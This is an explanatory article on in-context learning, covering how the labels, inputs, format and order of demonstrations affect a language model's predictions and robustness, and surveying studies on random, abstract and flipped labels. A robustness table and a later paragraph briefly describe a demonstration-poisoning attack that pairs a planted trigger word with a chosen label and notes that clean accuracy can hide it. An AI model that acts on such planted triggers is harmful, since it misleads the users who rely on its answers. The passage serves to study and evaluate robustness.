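# In-context learning: how demonstrations shape a language model's predictions and its robustness

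## In-context learning, demonstrations and robustness

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to carry out a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. Each worked example, or demonstration, pairs an input with its output. A prompt for sorting restaurant reviews could look like this:

```
The dumplings were worth the queue. → positive
Our soup arrived cold, twice. → negative
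Friendly staff and a superb fish curry. → positive
We waited an hour for stale bread. →
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, and the fourth is the query, the new input that the model must answer. No line states the task, but a person reading the three pairs will see that the word after each arrow gives the reviewer's verdict, and will write "negative" at the end. A language model predicts how a text continues, and a capable one also continues this text with "negative".

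Suppose someone swaps the first two lines, labels the cold soup "positive" by mistake, or happens to pick only reviews that mention the staff. The person would probably still give the same answer, but the model might not. Robustness is how little predictions worsen when the demonstrations or the query change in ways that should not matter. It matters in practice because whoever writes such a prompt often uses one set of demonstrations for every later query.

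### Definition and origin

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the term "in-context learning" its present use. The paper introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Brown, Mann and colleagues credit the earlier GPT-2 work with a first attempt at in-context learning. They called a prompt with no demonstrations zero-shot, a prompt with one demonstration one-shot, and a prompt with a handful or more few-shot, and these names are still used. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Prompts with dozens to thousands of demonstrations are now called many-shot.

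Let x be the query and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) the k demonstrations. In-context learning picks the label

**ŷ = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)**

Here C is the label space, the set of answers the task allows ("positive" and "negative" above). P is the probability that the model gives to y as the continuation of the text, and "argmax" picks the y with the highest probability. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compare this rule with the zero-shot rule, argmax P(y | x), which yields the model's prior, or what it would predict from pre-training alone. The two rules use the same weights and differ only in the text to the right of the bar, so every effect of a demonstration is an effect of extra text on a fixed model.

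A language model spreads its probability over every possible next token, including many that are not labels. Suppose it gives "negative" 0.60 and "positive" 0.20 after the last arrow, with the rest going to other words. The rule compares only the two labels, so the prediction is "negative". If that is the right label, the margin (its log-probability minus that of the wrong label) is ln 0.60 − ln 0.20, or about 1.1 nats (natural-log units). A bad demonstration could cut that margin to 0.1 without changing the answer, so label probabilities can shift considerably without affecting accuracy.

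Each additional token lowers an answer's total probability, so scores need to be corrected for length. Brown and colleagues mostly compared likelihood per token. On three datasets they instead divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after only "Answer:", which removes the advantage of common phrases. The accuracy that researchers report depends on these scoring choices, even though they aren't part of the model.

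Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, trains it on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. This changes the model's weights and so affects every later prompt, whereas a demonstration has an effect only while it is in the prompt. An instruction such as "Decide whether each review is positive or negative" also works through the prompt alone, but it describes the task without showing an instance. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify the table's contents or format. One demonstration settles both, but it also carries details that nobody meant as part of the task, such as its length, subject or tone. Many prompts combine instructions and demonstrations. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025), a survey of how the data in demonstrations affects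 in-context learning, defines the full context as an instruction, a set of demonstrations and a query.

GPT-3's results were evidence that in-context learning could work at scale. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. The prompts with demonstrations used a fill-in-the-blank format that the zero-shot prompt lacked, so the single demonstration may not be the only cause of the drop. Brown and colleagues guessed that models need several examples before they recognise the pattern. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

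They also listed as an advantage of few-shot prompting that it is less likely than fine-tuning to make a model learn accidental patterns in a narrow dataset. They went further for zero-shot prompting, listing "potential for robustness" and the avoidance of spurious correlations as advantages. On that view, demonstrations bring back some of the risk that comes with training data, though less than fine-tuning does.

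### The parts of a transformer

GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and each layer adds something to them. The running total at one position in the text is that position's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, but the stream itself does no processing. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

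*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic in two lines. If h with subscript ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, then

**h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (feed-forward output of layer ℓ)**

**P(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h_L))**

In the second line, L is the last layer, LN rescales the vector, W turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the restaurant prompt, the model computes the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" from the residual stream at the final arrow.

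The feed-forward part of a layer works on each position separately. Attention heads, 96 of them in each layer of GPT-3, move information between positions. A head computes weights over the positions it can read from, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the word "bank", whose vector starts out the same in every text and shifts towards "riverbank" when heads bring in information from words like "water" and "mud". Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer without attention layers could predict the next token only from the current one, as with "Obama" after "Barack". Attention heads must therefore carry any information from the three labelled reviews to the final arrow.

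Attention heads in these models use information only from the current position and earlier ones, so the vectors for a demonstration can depend on the demonstrations before it but not on those after it. Swapping two demonstrations therefore changes what the network computes. This means order can affect the model's predictions, but the architecture alone does not determine how much.

How far a result generalises depends partly on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model has had only pre-training, which teaches it to continue text. Developers usually train it further to follow requests and hold a conversation, which produces an instruction-tuned model. The largest model that Min and colleagues tested was the base version of GPT-3. In *DECODINGTRUST*, a broad assessment of trustworthiness, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which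 OpenAI had optimised for dialogue. They suspect that following instructions more closely also makes GPT-4 easier to mislead. Two studies of demonstrations can disagree because they tested different kinds of model.

### Kinds of robustness

"Robust to its demonstrations" can mean at least six things, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

| What varies | In the restaurant prompt | What a robust model does |
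|---|---|---|
| Order and choice | The same reviews in another order, or three other fair ones | Gives the same answer |
| Wrong or contradictory demonstrations | The cold soup carries the label "positive" | Still answers by the rule the other demonstrations follow |
| Correct but unrepresentative demonstrations | Accurately labelled reviews of power tools, or reviews in Shakespearean English | Does no worse than it would without them |
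| Spurious correlations | Every positive review mentions dessert | Still calls a complaint about dessert negative |
| Planted examples | An attacker adds the nonsense word "cf" to several bad reviews and labels them positive | Judges a query containing "cf" on its merits |
| Behaviour outside the task | The demonstrations contain insults or falsehoods | Answers unrelated requests as it did before |

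It is easy to agree that the order of demonstrations should not affect a model's predictions, but harder to agree on how wrong labels should affect them. A model that ignored the labels in its prompt would pass every robustness test that uses wrong labels, but it could never learn a new input-label mapping, such as one where "positive" means that the review mentions a price. Min and colleagues found that random labels barely reduced accuracy, but this may be because the models were not using the labels at all. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) instead uses tasks that models fail without demonstrations, so a model has no useful prior to correct a false example. In its four-demonstration set-up, the experimenters corrupt the prompt at each of the four positions in turn, with three runs per position, giving 720 comparisons for each task with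 60 queries.

Correct demonstrations can also reduce a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered only the inputs of demonstrations, keeping each a correct instance of its task, and found that accuracy could still fall substantially. Such failures include those caused by distribution shift, where the demonstrations' inputs differ in kind from the queries the model later receives.

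A spurious correlation is a feature that occurs with a label in the demonstrations without determining it. Such correlations can arise by accident, and some should be expected with only three or four demonstrations. An attacker can exploit the same weakness deliberately by planting an example that pairs a chosen trigger with a label. Since the attack may not affect ordinary queries, accuracy on a clean test set can look normal even when the trigger works every time, so Wang and colleagues measure clean accuracy and the trigger's success separately. The clean test set also doesn't measure behaviour outside the task, because all its queries belong to the task.

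### Averages, variation and the worst case

Suppose two models are each tested with five sets of demonstrations. One scores 80% with every set, while the other scores 92% with four of them and 32% with the fifth. Both average 80%, but few people would call them equally dependable. The average estimates accuracy over many draws of demonstrations, the variation shows how much accuracy depends on the draw, and the worst case shows the accuracy an unlucky user gets.

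Much of the early evidence consists of averages. Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of demonstrations for each test question, so the GPT-3 scores above combine lucky and unlucky draws without measuring how much they differ. Some later work also considers the worst case, such as Schoch and Ji's method, which counts a pool of examples as stable only if prompts drawn from it beat prompts drawn from the full training set in both average and worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy depends on how many sets of demonstrations the experimenters tried, because the worst of 500 will usually be lower than the worst of five.

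Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a plain instruction to solve the problem step by step with prompts containing three randomly chosen successful solutions. They tested three small open models and repeated each experiment five times. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the solutions raised Gemma 4's score from 67.7% to 77.9%, but lowered Qwen3's from 83.2% to 79.8% and Ministral 3's from 87.5% to 68.1%. The mean fell by about four points, which is close to the change for Qwen3 but not for the other two. The effect also varied by task, as demonstrations raised Ministral 3's score by four points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. These models are far from the strongest of 2026, but the results are a reason not to summarize the effect of demonstrations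 with a single number.

In 2023 researchers had only begun to study how demonstrations affect a model's robustness. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) noted that robustness research had dealt mainly with the choice and order of demonstrations, and described deliberate changes to them as unexplored. Wang and colleagues wrote that several studies had examined the role of demonstrations, but "we still lack sufficient understanding of how they affect the model robustness". Two years later Schoch and Ji found that systematic analysis from the perspective of the demonstration data had still been "largely overlooked". The rest of this section examines how far work since 2023 has closed that gap.

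## What a model uses in its demonstrations: labels, inputs and format

A demonstration carries several kinds of information. The line "Our soup arrived cold, twice. → negative" pairs a review with its correct label. It also shows what sort of text to expect, which words can serve as answers, and that an answer follows each arrow. In 2022, Min and colleagues disrupted each of these aspects separately and found that incorrect labels reduced performance surprisingly little. Their experiments support a narrower claim than "labels do not matter".

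### Four aspects of a demonstration

Min and colleagues distinguish the input-label mapping (whether each input stands next to its correct label), the distribution of the inputs (what kind of text they are), the label space, and the format. By format they mean only the pairing of an input with a label. Applied to the soup review, their variants look like this:

| Variant | The demonstration becomes | Correct mapping | Task's own inputs | Label space | Pairing |
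|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Our soup arrived cold, twice. → negative | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random labels | Our soup arrived cold, twice. → positive | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | The council will repaint the bridge in May. → positive | no | no | yes | yes |
| Random English words | Our soup arrived cold, twice. → wave | no | yes | no | yes |
| Inputs only | Our soup arrived cold, twice. | no | yes | no | no |
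| Labels only | positive | no | no | yes | no |

A sentence about a bridge has no correct label, so only the first row preserves the mapping from inputs to labels. The random-label prompt is therefore the fair comparison for the third and fourth rows. The last two rows isolate the effect of pairing inputs with labels. "Inputs only" removes the words from the random-words prompt, and "labels only" removes the sentences from the out-of-distribution prompt.

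Min and colleagues drew each random label uniformly from the label space, so in a task with two labels, about half of these labels are still correct.

### Direct and channel prompting

The experiments used six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two methods of prediction, which makes 12 set-ups. Direct prompting is the rule given earlier, where the model reads the query and the most probable label wins. Channel prompting turns this round. The model reads a label, and the winner is the label after which the query itself is most probable:

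**channel: ŷ = argmax over y in C of P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)**

By Bayes' theorem, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · P(y), where x is the input and y is the label. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, a model with perfectly consistent probabilities would choose the same label whether it compared P(y | x) or P(x | y). Real models' probabilities are not perfectly consistent, so the two methods can choose different labels. In the restaurant prompt, a channel model compares the probability of "We waited an hour for stale bread" after "negative" with its probability after "positive". It scores every word of the review without having to generate a label. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for demonstrations and found that it varied less than direct prompting and had better worst-case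 accuracy.

### The results of 2022

Min and colleagues tested models on 26 datasets (16 classification and 10 multiple choice), with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They usually drew five sets of demonstrations per dataset, but because of cost they tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six datasets, with three sets each. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

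Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, demonstrations kept most of their benefit in some set-ups. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

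Scores rose little after about eight demonstrations, even with correct labels. In ordinary supervised training, adding labelled examples beyond that number usually helps a good deal. Min and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples is enough to show the type of text, the possible labels and the format, while a larger number mainly helps the model learn which label goes with which input.

The other tests used nine datasets and two models, GPT-J and MetaICL (a version of GPT-2 trained further on many tasks laid out as demonstrations). Replacing the task's own inputs with sentences from a news corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, MetaICL with direct prompting, the inputs had almost no influence. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J with direct prompting did worse with the news sentences in its demonstrations than with no demonstrations.

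Using random English words as labels lowers performance by 5 to 16 points with direct prompting but by at most 2 points with channel prompting. This is consistent with how the methods work, since a direct model has to generate the label and a channel model only conditions on it.

Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. But when the demonstrations paired random sentences with random labels from the right set, MetaICL with direct prompting kept 95% of its gain in classification. In another variant, every demonstration repeated the query with a random label. This did worse than most of the other variants, even though the inputs matched the query exactly. Min and colleagues think the repeated text looks like part of the separator between examples, which changes the format.

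The finding about missing labels has held up in newer work. *Seeing the Unseen*, a 2026 study of illicit promotion detection, found that demonstrations without labels did worse than no demonstrations. The other figures may not hold for current models, because none of the six models tested was an instruction-tuned assistant, and most were given the task only through the demonstrations.

### What the average hides

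Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over datasets conceals large differences between them. They ran similar experiments on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), and reported each dataset separately. They also proposed two measures. Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to accuracy y against the percentage s of correct labels in the prompt:

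**y = β₀ + β₁s**

The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), is the share of the benefit of demonstrations that disappears when the labels become random:

**GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)**

Yoo and colleagues clip this ratio to a range from 0, where random labels do as well as correct ones, to 1, where random labels leave none of the benefit.

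In their own set-up, the slope across all the datasets was 0.309, so a prompt with only wrong labels would score about 31 points below one with only correct labels. Random labels in a two-label task are right half the time, so they would lower the score by about 15 points, far more than Min and colleagues' average of 2.6. Slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

The ratio varies just as much. SST-2 asks for the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and TREC asks what type of answer a question calls for. Applying the formula to Yoo and colleagues' accuracies gives:

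| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | GLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 0.24 |
| SST-2, GPT-J | 75.5% | 90.3% | 53.6% | 1 (clipped) |
| TREC, GPT-NeoX | 21.2% | 67.4% | 42.6% | 0.54 |
| TREC, GPT-J | 21.6% | 49.2% | 28.1% | 0.77 |

GPT-NeoX and GPT-J have almost the same accuracy on SST-2 when the demonstrations have correct labels. Random labels lower GPT-NeoX's accuracy by 3 points and GPT-J's by 37, which leaves GPT-J well below its accuracy with no demonstrations.

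The most extreme slope, 0.815, comes from a hate-speech dataset in which about 89% of the texts share one label, so replacing correct labels with wrong ones also changes how often each label appears in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues also tested shuffling the correct labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the mapping between texts and labels but keeps the label proportions. On this dataset, GPT-J scored 87.7% with shuffled labels and 80.5% with correct ones, so label proportions, rather than the mapping, probably explain most of the effect. On SST-2, however, shuffling cut GPT-J's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.0%. Yoo and colleagues also repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt, and still found average slopes of 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The mapping therefore did matter, but the 0.815 slope is a poor measure of how much.

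Part of the disagreement comes from the choice between legitimate experimental set-ups. Yoo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to wrong labels with channel prompting, more detailed templates, or calibration, a correction for a model's general preference for certain labels. Models were more sensitive when given more demonstrations. Larger models were also generally more sensitive, but sensitivity levelled off at around 6 billion weights while accuracy kept rising. The effect of wrong labels became much larger when they switched from channel to direct prompting, from macro-F1 to accuracy, and from five datasets to all 17.

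### Why insensitivity can be misleading

Wrong labels can hardly lower a model's accuracy on a task it already cannot do. One of the 17 datasets asks whether two medical questions mean the same thing. GPT-NeoX scored 51.9% on it with correct labels, 51.1% with random labels and 49.3% with only wrong ones. Its accuracy barely changed, but guessing would do about as well. Yoo and colleagues found that the datasets with slopes below 0.1 were generally ones where the model struggled to beat guessing. Min and colleagues note in a footnote that, with direct prompting, three of their models were not significantly better than random guessing on many classification datasets. Such cases bring the average effect of wrong labels closer to zero.

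A model that already knows a task can look insensitive to the labels in its demonstrations even when they affect it. If its prior strongly favours the right label, wrong labels in the demonstrations can reduce that label's lead over the alternatives without changing the answer, so accuracy stays the same. This is probably true of many queries in familiar tasks such as sentiment classification, and well-known benchmarks include many such tasks.

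Tasks that a model does badly without demonstrations are a fairer test of how much the labels matter. TREC is close to such a task, since both models scored about 21% without demonstrations and far more with correctly labeled ones. Random labels removed more than half of that gain. Yoo and colleagues also replaced the label words with letters or numbers while keeping the mapping intact. Models did better with these than with real label words assigned at random, so they could learn something from the mapping even when the labels had no meaning related to the task.

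### The label space in later models

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, offer an explanation of why wrong labels can cost so little. They let four instruction-tuned models answer freely, then sorted the answers into three groups: outside the label space, inside it but in a wording that the scoring script did not recognise, and valid. If five demonstrations turned an invalid answer into a valid and correct one, they credited the label space or the format. For answers that were valid both with and without demonstrations, they computed

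**discrimination = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / N**

where N is the number of queries. Most of the improvement came from the label space and format. Discrimination was unstable, and on each of the nine classification datasets it was negative for at least one model. When Long and colleagues made every label in the prompt wrong, discrimination fell sharply, but demonstrations produced about as many newly valid answers as before. An instruction that listed the permitted labels did roughly as well as demonstrations for three of the four models.

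This account does not directly apply to the 2022 experiments, because Min and colleagues compared only the permitted labels, so the model could not lose points by giving any other answer. Performance still fell by 5 to 16 points when they replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random English words. The label space must therefore also affect the model's choice among permitted answers.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested base models of up to 8 billion weights on identifying an animal from its description as a dog, cat, bird or fish. Three models scored 78% to 92% with correct, balanced demonstrations and 45% to 73% with random labels. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, accuracy on queries with a different answer was 0%. In a two-animal version with nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to the nonsense words and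 less than 0.2% to "dog" when "dog" was the correct answer.

Liu's conclusion that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers seems too strong for real words. When "dog" was missing from the labels in the four-animal task, the smallest model almost never chose it, but the other two still got 44% and 46% of the dog queries right. The experiment does show that random labels damage the demonstrations only mildly, because they usually still include every permitted answer.

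How closely the demonstrations resemble the query also matters. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort reports of political violence in Pakistan, using the 20 most similar labelled reports as demonstrations. Swapping category labels in the demonstrations, while leaving the texts and the written definitions unchanged, lowered Mistral-7B's score from 0.774 to 0.455 and that of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B from 0.806 to 0.430, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the most common label among the retrieved reports, without a language model, recovered about nine-tenths of the gain that Mistral got from demonstrations. Examples similar to a query usually share its label, so their labels are much stronger evidence about the answer than the labels of 16 randomly chosen examples.

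### Which tokens carry the performance

Min and colleagues treated format as a single property, whereas *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined its parts. The paper divided the tokens of a prompt, apart from the instruction and the labels, into three types. Template tokens are the fixed parts, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Stopword tokens are punctuation and common function words, and content tokens are the rest of each input. A type counts as performance-critical if accuracy rises markedly when the query can attend only to that type, and falls markedly when the query can attend to everything except that type.

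To test this, they let the model process the whole prompt and then blocked attention from the query to the chosen positions. These are the averages over six datasets for the 33-billion-weight Llama model, with four demonstrations:

| What the query can read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 54.6% |
| Content tokens and labels | 47.9% |
| Template tokens and labels | 79.2% |
| Everything except content tokens | 80.1% |
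| Everything except template tokens | 48.9% |
| Everything | 81.6% |

"Answer:" matters more than the article before it because attention heads have already brought information there from the preceding text by the time the query attends to it. Bai and colleagues checked this by deleting the content words from the prompt, so that no other position could pick up information from them. Accuracy fell to 70.4%, about 10 points lower than when they had only hidden those words from the query. The inputs matter, as Min and colleagues found, but much of their influence reaches the query through the template.

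Models also do much better when the template's wording is meaningful, and a meaningless template works better if it is the same in every demonstration. Bai and colleagues replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" with strings such as "dsafjkldafdsajk:". The 33-billion-weight model's average fell from 81.6% to 68.2% when every demonstration used the same strings, and to 64.2% when each used new ones. The 7-billion-weight model's average fell from 74.8% to 15.5% and 11.6% respectively.

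Deleting the template from both the demonstrations and the query reduced accuracy to 0%, but restoring the last token before the answer brought it back. The model had lost its cue to give a label, so the drop is weak evidence about how it uses the demonstrations. The reliance on templates may also be weaker in newer models. In Gemma 3 4B, average accuracy on three datasets was 81.4% with the template tokens blocked and 85.6% with the content tokens blocked. Bai and colleagues always left the labels visible, so their experiments cannot show whether the labels need to be correct.

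### How far "labels do not matter" goes

Min and colleagues say their findings suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the mapping from inputs to labels in the demonstrations. They conclude that models do learn if the term includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. The claim that models do not learn new tasks goes beyond the evidence, because most of the benchmarks were tasks that a model could plausibly have met in pre-training. In a reply to reviewers, Min and colleagues expected random labels to fail where pre-training had provided little evidence of the mapping, and for such problems they advised collecting labelled data and fine-tuning. Experiments that systematically flip the labels test more directly whether models learn the mapping from demonstrations, and for some models their results support a different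 conclusion.

The 2022 results show that a gain from demonstrations does not prove that a model has used their labels. Someone with unlabelled reviews could label them at random and get much of the benefit of a correctly labelled set, at least with the models of that time. Attributing the whole gain to learning from the examples therefore overstates how much the model learned.

The small average loss also doesn't show that a model is robust. In the same reply, Min and colleagues pointed out that ignoring the mapping doesn't make a model robust to other features of its demonstrations, and their tests found larger losses from unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar labels. Individual answers can also change while accuracy stays stable. Long and colleagues found that adding demonstrations turned many wrong answers right and a comparable number of right answers wrong. If random labels corrected 10 answers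 in 100 and spoiled 12, accuracy would fall by only 2 points although 22 answers had changed. An average loss of 2.6 points is compatible with that much change, and a person who depends on one particular answer would have no way of knowing whether it had been corrected or spoiled.

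## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

A model that saw many reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" in pre-training needs the restaurant prompt only to identify the task. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. They call it task learning when a model works out from the pairs themselves which label goes with which kind of input. Min and colleagues claim that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, which would mean that demonstrations work only through task recognition.

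### Separating the two abilities

Task recognition uses the inputs and the labels in the demonstrations, but not their pairing. If a model did nothing else, its prediction for a query x would satisfy

**P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})**

The left side depends on how labels are paired with inputs, while the right side depends only on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels. Shuffling the labels among the reviews would therefore not change any prediction. The model identifies the task and then answers from its prior. Task learning is the ability to capture a new input-label mapping, so it works only if the pairs follow a rule.

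Pan and colleagues separate the abilities by changing the labels. Their "gold" demonstrations have correct labels, so both abilities can help. Their "random" demonstrations have random labels, as in Min and colleagues' test, which leaves only recognition. Their "abstract" demonstrations use numbers, letters or symbols as labels, in a template with no wording about the task. Models tend to associate "0" with "negative", so Pan and colleagues assign the symbols to the labels afresh for every prompt. A model that recognises the task as sentiment classification must then still learn what "0" means from the demonstrations in that prompt.

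The table shows what each ability would predict for the complaint about stale bread. It includes flipped labels, which other experiments use.

| Condition | Labels for dumplings, soup, curry | Answer by recognition alone | Answer by learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | positive, negative, positive | negative | negative |
| Random | positive, positive, negative | negative | no rule to apply |
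| Abstract | 1, 0, 1 | a guess | 0 |
| Flipped | negative, positive, negative | negative | positive |

### Model size and number of demonstrations

Pan and colleagues tested base models from three families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) on 16 classification datasets, with 8 to 32 demonstrations. The models had between 350 million and 175 billion weights.

With random labels, accuracy hardly changed as model size or the number of demonstrations increased. Even with 350 million weights and 8 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance and OPT scored about 5 points above. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. Given 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with abstract labels than with random ones. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations with abstract labels to match their accuracy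 with correct labels, but the largest LLaMA model fell short. Abstract labels worked better for sentiment than for the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

These results help explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels had so little effect. Most of their experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of at most 13 billion weights. Pan and colleagues also found that correct labels added little in this range.

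However, neither condition isolates its ability perfectly. A model that learns from pairs will also be affected by wrong pairs, so a growing sensitivity to random labels could hide an improvement in recognition in large models. Abstract labels still allow some recognition, because a model that has identified sentiment as what varies between the reviews only has to learn which of two symbols means "positive". Pan and colleagues concede that what they measure as learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to a concept from pre-training.

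Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, avoided this problem with a task that could not have been in any model's pre-training data. They had models predict who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. Every LLaMA-2 model did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. Of the other models tested, only a small instruction-tuned one failed. A model may learn from pre-training that people write differently, but it could not have learned there how these two people write, so it must have learned that from the demonstrations.

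Evidence for the distinction also comes from inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing one group of attention heads destroys recognition, while removing another mainly lowers accuracy.

### Competition during pre-training

The two abilities may also develop at each other's expense. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pre-training. They counted competition between one checkpoint and the next when accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels moved in opposite directions, each by more than one percentage point. Every model they tested showed some competition. It occurred in 37.5% of the 16 intervals for OLMo-7B and 56% for MiniCPM-2B.

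They measured the intensity of competition between the two abilities by dividing the loss in one by the gain in the other. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The share of intervals with competition also depends heavily on the number of checkpoints. For Pythia-6.9B it rises from 12.5% with 8 checkpoints to 53% with 32, while for MiniCPM-2B it falls from 62.5% to 37.5%. The correlation is based on only a few models, and model size could explain part of it, because larger Pythia models generally had less intense competition and larger models usually perform better.

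A further experiment better supports the idea that the abilities peak at different times. Wang and colleagues combined the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, the one that did best with random labels and the one that did best with abstract labels. The pair averaged 56.3% over 16 datasets, compared with 44.6% for Pythia-1B alone and 51.7% for Pythia-12B. But combining two randomly chosen checkpoints already gave 52.7%, so choosing the best ones added only about 3.6 points.

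### Why flipped labels are a sharper test

When labels are random, a model that ignores the input-label pairs will keep its accuracy, but so may a model that uses them and falls back on its prior when they follow no rule. Flipped labels follow a consistent but wrong rule, with every good review labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". Recognising the known task and learning the new rule then lead to opposite answers, so each answer shows which had the stronger effect.

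When the demonstrations' labels are flipped in a two-label task, a model that normally gets 80% right will score 20% against the true labels if it reverses every answer. A score near 50% means that neither the model's prior nor the demonstrations clearly determined its answers. Some researchers score against the flipped labels instead, so a high score means that the model followed the demonstrations.

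### Scale and instruction tuning

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in six tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label, and scored answers against the true labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when all of them were wrong. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models changed their answers much less and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale.

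The evidence for this conclusion has weaknesses. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, but flipped labels only reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues classed it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes the argument partly circular. They also did not know the sizes of several OpenAI models, including text-davinci-002. The three PaLM models provide the cleanest comparison because they had the same training data and differed only in size. A later replication, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), supports the general trend. Using 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts per dataset, it found that flipped labels affected larger models more, with and without instruction tuning.

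The one exception was a dataset that involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where even small models moved towards the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues could not explain why. A likely reason is that the models had only a weak prior about how to apply those two labels.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. Nearly every model scored higher with unrelated labels than with flipped ones. The gap was largest for text-curie-001, a medium-sized model, which scored up to 74 points higher with unrelated labels on SST-2. It could learn to use arbitrary labels but not to reverse the meaning of familiar ones.

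Instruction tuning made this difference larger. The instruction-tuned version of the smallest PaLM model beat the original by 9.6 points with unrelated labels. But no instruction-tuned PaLM model scored below random guessing when all the labels were flipped, as it would have if it had followed them. This may not hold for instruction tuning in general, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and readily followed flipped labels. The effect seems to depend on what the extra training rewards. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, and this restored their ability to follow flipped labels even though the training included none.

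### Priors that persist

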